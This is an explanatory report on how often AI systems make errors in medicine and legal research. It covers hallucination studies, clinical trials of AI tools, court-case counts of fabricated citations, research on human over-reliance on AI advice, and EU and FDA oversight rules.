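Yubin Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven medical tasks in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for the four models specialized in medicine. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its share of hallucination-free responses from 87.6% to more than 97%. Newer models have replaced the leading ones in the study, so these figures don't indicate current error rates. The evaluation used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which carries the risks of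 grader error described earlier.

The physicians' audit of the remaining errors may be less dated. The physicians attributed 64–72% of these errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge. For example, a model might treat a rash that followed a drug as the reason for prescribing it, and looking up the drug would not correct that mistake. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations, but this figure does not show how many answers contain one.

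Fewer studies have used actual patients. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues published one in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025, based on 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Experienced physicians judged 2.8% of an AI system's recommendations potentially harmful, compared with 4.6% of the treating doctors' recommendations. The AI's rate corresponds to about 13 visits, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.6% to 4.8%. The study is far too small to test for errors as rare as 1 in 10,000.

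Robert Korom and colleagues at the clinic operator Penda Health and at OpenAI studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi in 2025. During some visits, a language model checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures measure how clinicians performed with the tool, not how often its advice was wrong, because clinicians could ignore a bad warning.

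AI scribes, which write a note from a recorded consultation, are widely used, but their errors are harder to count. A randomized trial by Paul Lukac and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to neither and covered about 72,000 visits. Physicians who used the scribes said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Both results depend on busy physicians noticing and reporting errors, so errors may be more common than the single safety event suggests.

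Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that language models wrote from mock consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those hallucinations as major. At that rate, a 20-sentence note would contain 0.29 hallucinated sentences on average, so up to 29% of such notes could contain at least one. Neither the 1.47% nor the 44% measures errors in real care, because the consultations were staged.

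### Can confidence scores find the medical errors?

Thomas Savage and colleagues (2025) compared several confidence scores on questions about diagnosis and treatment. Similarity among repeated answers was the best score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 depending on the model and questions, but its values were poorly calibrated. The confidence that models stated was consistently too high. The probes that Jafar and colleagues tested on medical questions from new sources ranked answers less well, with an average AUROC of 0.558.

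Suppose the hospitals send the least confident 20% of the dosing assistant's answers to a pharmacist. If errors are rare and the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the pharmacist would review 62% of the wrong doses at an AUROC of 0.79, but only 26% at an AUROC of 0.558. A random 20% of answers would include 20% of the wrong doses. If the assistant made 10,000 errors a year, 3,800 would go unchecked even at the higher AUROC.

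### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes and have a language model answer from the results. In the best-known measurement of their errors, published in 2025 and cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. They counted a response as hallucinated if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it, so most of these errors were subtler than an invented case.

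Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but they were not equally reliable. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered about 20% accurately and gave incomplete replies or refusals to most of the rest. Excluding incomplete replies and refusals, about 21% of the answers from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with 46% from Ask Practical Law AI. The tests took place in 2024, and the vendors have changed their products since, so these figures are out of date.

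In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison on about 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three legal products scored 74% to 78% overall, and a group of lawyers scored 69%. The scores combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and whether a lawyer could use the answer as written, so subtracting them from 100% does not give a hallucination rate. The study shows that a tool can make many errors and still do better than the people it assists.

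### Why a count of court cases is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated fabrications. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Most of them involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). For a Georgia case from May 2026, the database lists two fabricated and two misrepresented precedents. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

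There were 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody knows how many documents people filed with AI help in that time, so the rate is unknown. It would be about 0.4% if they filed 100,000 documents and about 0.004% if they filed 10 million.

The numerator is also incomplete. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material. This excludes fabrications that nobody noticed, those that an opponent pointed out but the judge did not address, and those that a lawyer caught before filing. The count is therefore a poor measure of how often the tools themselves make errors. Coverage is better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

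Changes in the count are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but the count would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully or judges tired of writing about the problem.

The decline is probably smaller than it looks, because some cases are added to the database late. The quarterly figures total 1,390 cases, 944 of them from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 cases in the whole database on December 29, 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, about 230 of the older cases entered the database after that date. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as more cases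 are added.

Measuring the error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings against court records. Software can do much of this, because a cited case either exists or doesn't. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes a lawyer, and lawyers may disagree. Invented citations are therefore easier to count and prevent than misread ones, and their number could fall while the number of misread citations stays the same or rises.

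### How people use answers and confidence

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations increased their trust even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

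Professionals also follow wrong advice. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians with training in AI worked through written cases using ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors in some of the recommendations given to half the physicians. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by incorrect AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced readers were right 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

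The wording of a warning affects how well it works. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. Participants were less likely to agree with the system, and more often correct, when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The participants were not clinicians, and a nurse who sees the same hedge on every answer may learn to ignore it.

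Showing people a model's confidence does not always improve their decisions. In experiments by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020), people appropriately relied on a model more when it displayed high confidence and less when it displayed low confidence, but their final decisions were no more accurate. A person can correct a model's doubtful answers only by knowing something that the model doesn't. A nurse who can't work out the dose independently needs to know whom to call, and a confidence score of 0.7 doesn't provide that information.

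### Reviewers who rarely see an error

The earlier calculations for layered checks assumed that a pharmacist misses 10% of errors, however rare the errors are. But Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they stop looking sooner. Volunteers searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

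If the checking model removes 90% of the assistant's 10,000 wrong doses, the pharmacist faces 1,000 errors among about a million answers, or one in a thousand. Wolfe's volunteers were not pharmacists, and checking a dose is not a visual search. But if the pharmacist's miss rate also rose, from 10% to 30%, 300 wrong doses a year would reach nurses instead of 100.

If half the doses in a test contain planted errors, the pharmacist will be unusually alert, and the measured miss rate may be several times too low. The hospitals should instead plant errors unannounced in ordinary work, where errors are rare, although collecting enough of them will take much longer. Planting more errors could keep the pharmacist alert, but the measured rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

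### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to be "appropriately" accurate for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article does not set a maximum error rate or mention calibration. A developer could comply by declaring a single accuracy figure, without indicating which answers are doubtful.

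Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyze data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. The experiments above suggest that awareness alone won't make oversight effective.

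These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to *The National Law Review*. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, a group that included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

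The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that counts as a device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals does not count, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA explains how it interprets this condition in guidance it revised in January 2026. Whether the dosing assistant is a device could therefore depend partly on whether it shows its sources and calculations, though a busy nurse may not read them.

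For AI that counts as a device, a draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant patient groups, and that they plan how to monitor performance after release. A separate guidance lets developers get specified updates approved in advance if they describe how they will test each one. Such guidance is not binding and does not set a general limit on errors.

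Binding federal rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault, but like the court cases, they cover only harms that someone noticed. To calculate an error rate, the FDA would also need to know how many answers each system gave and how many errors went unreported.
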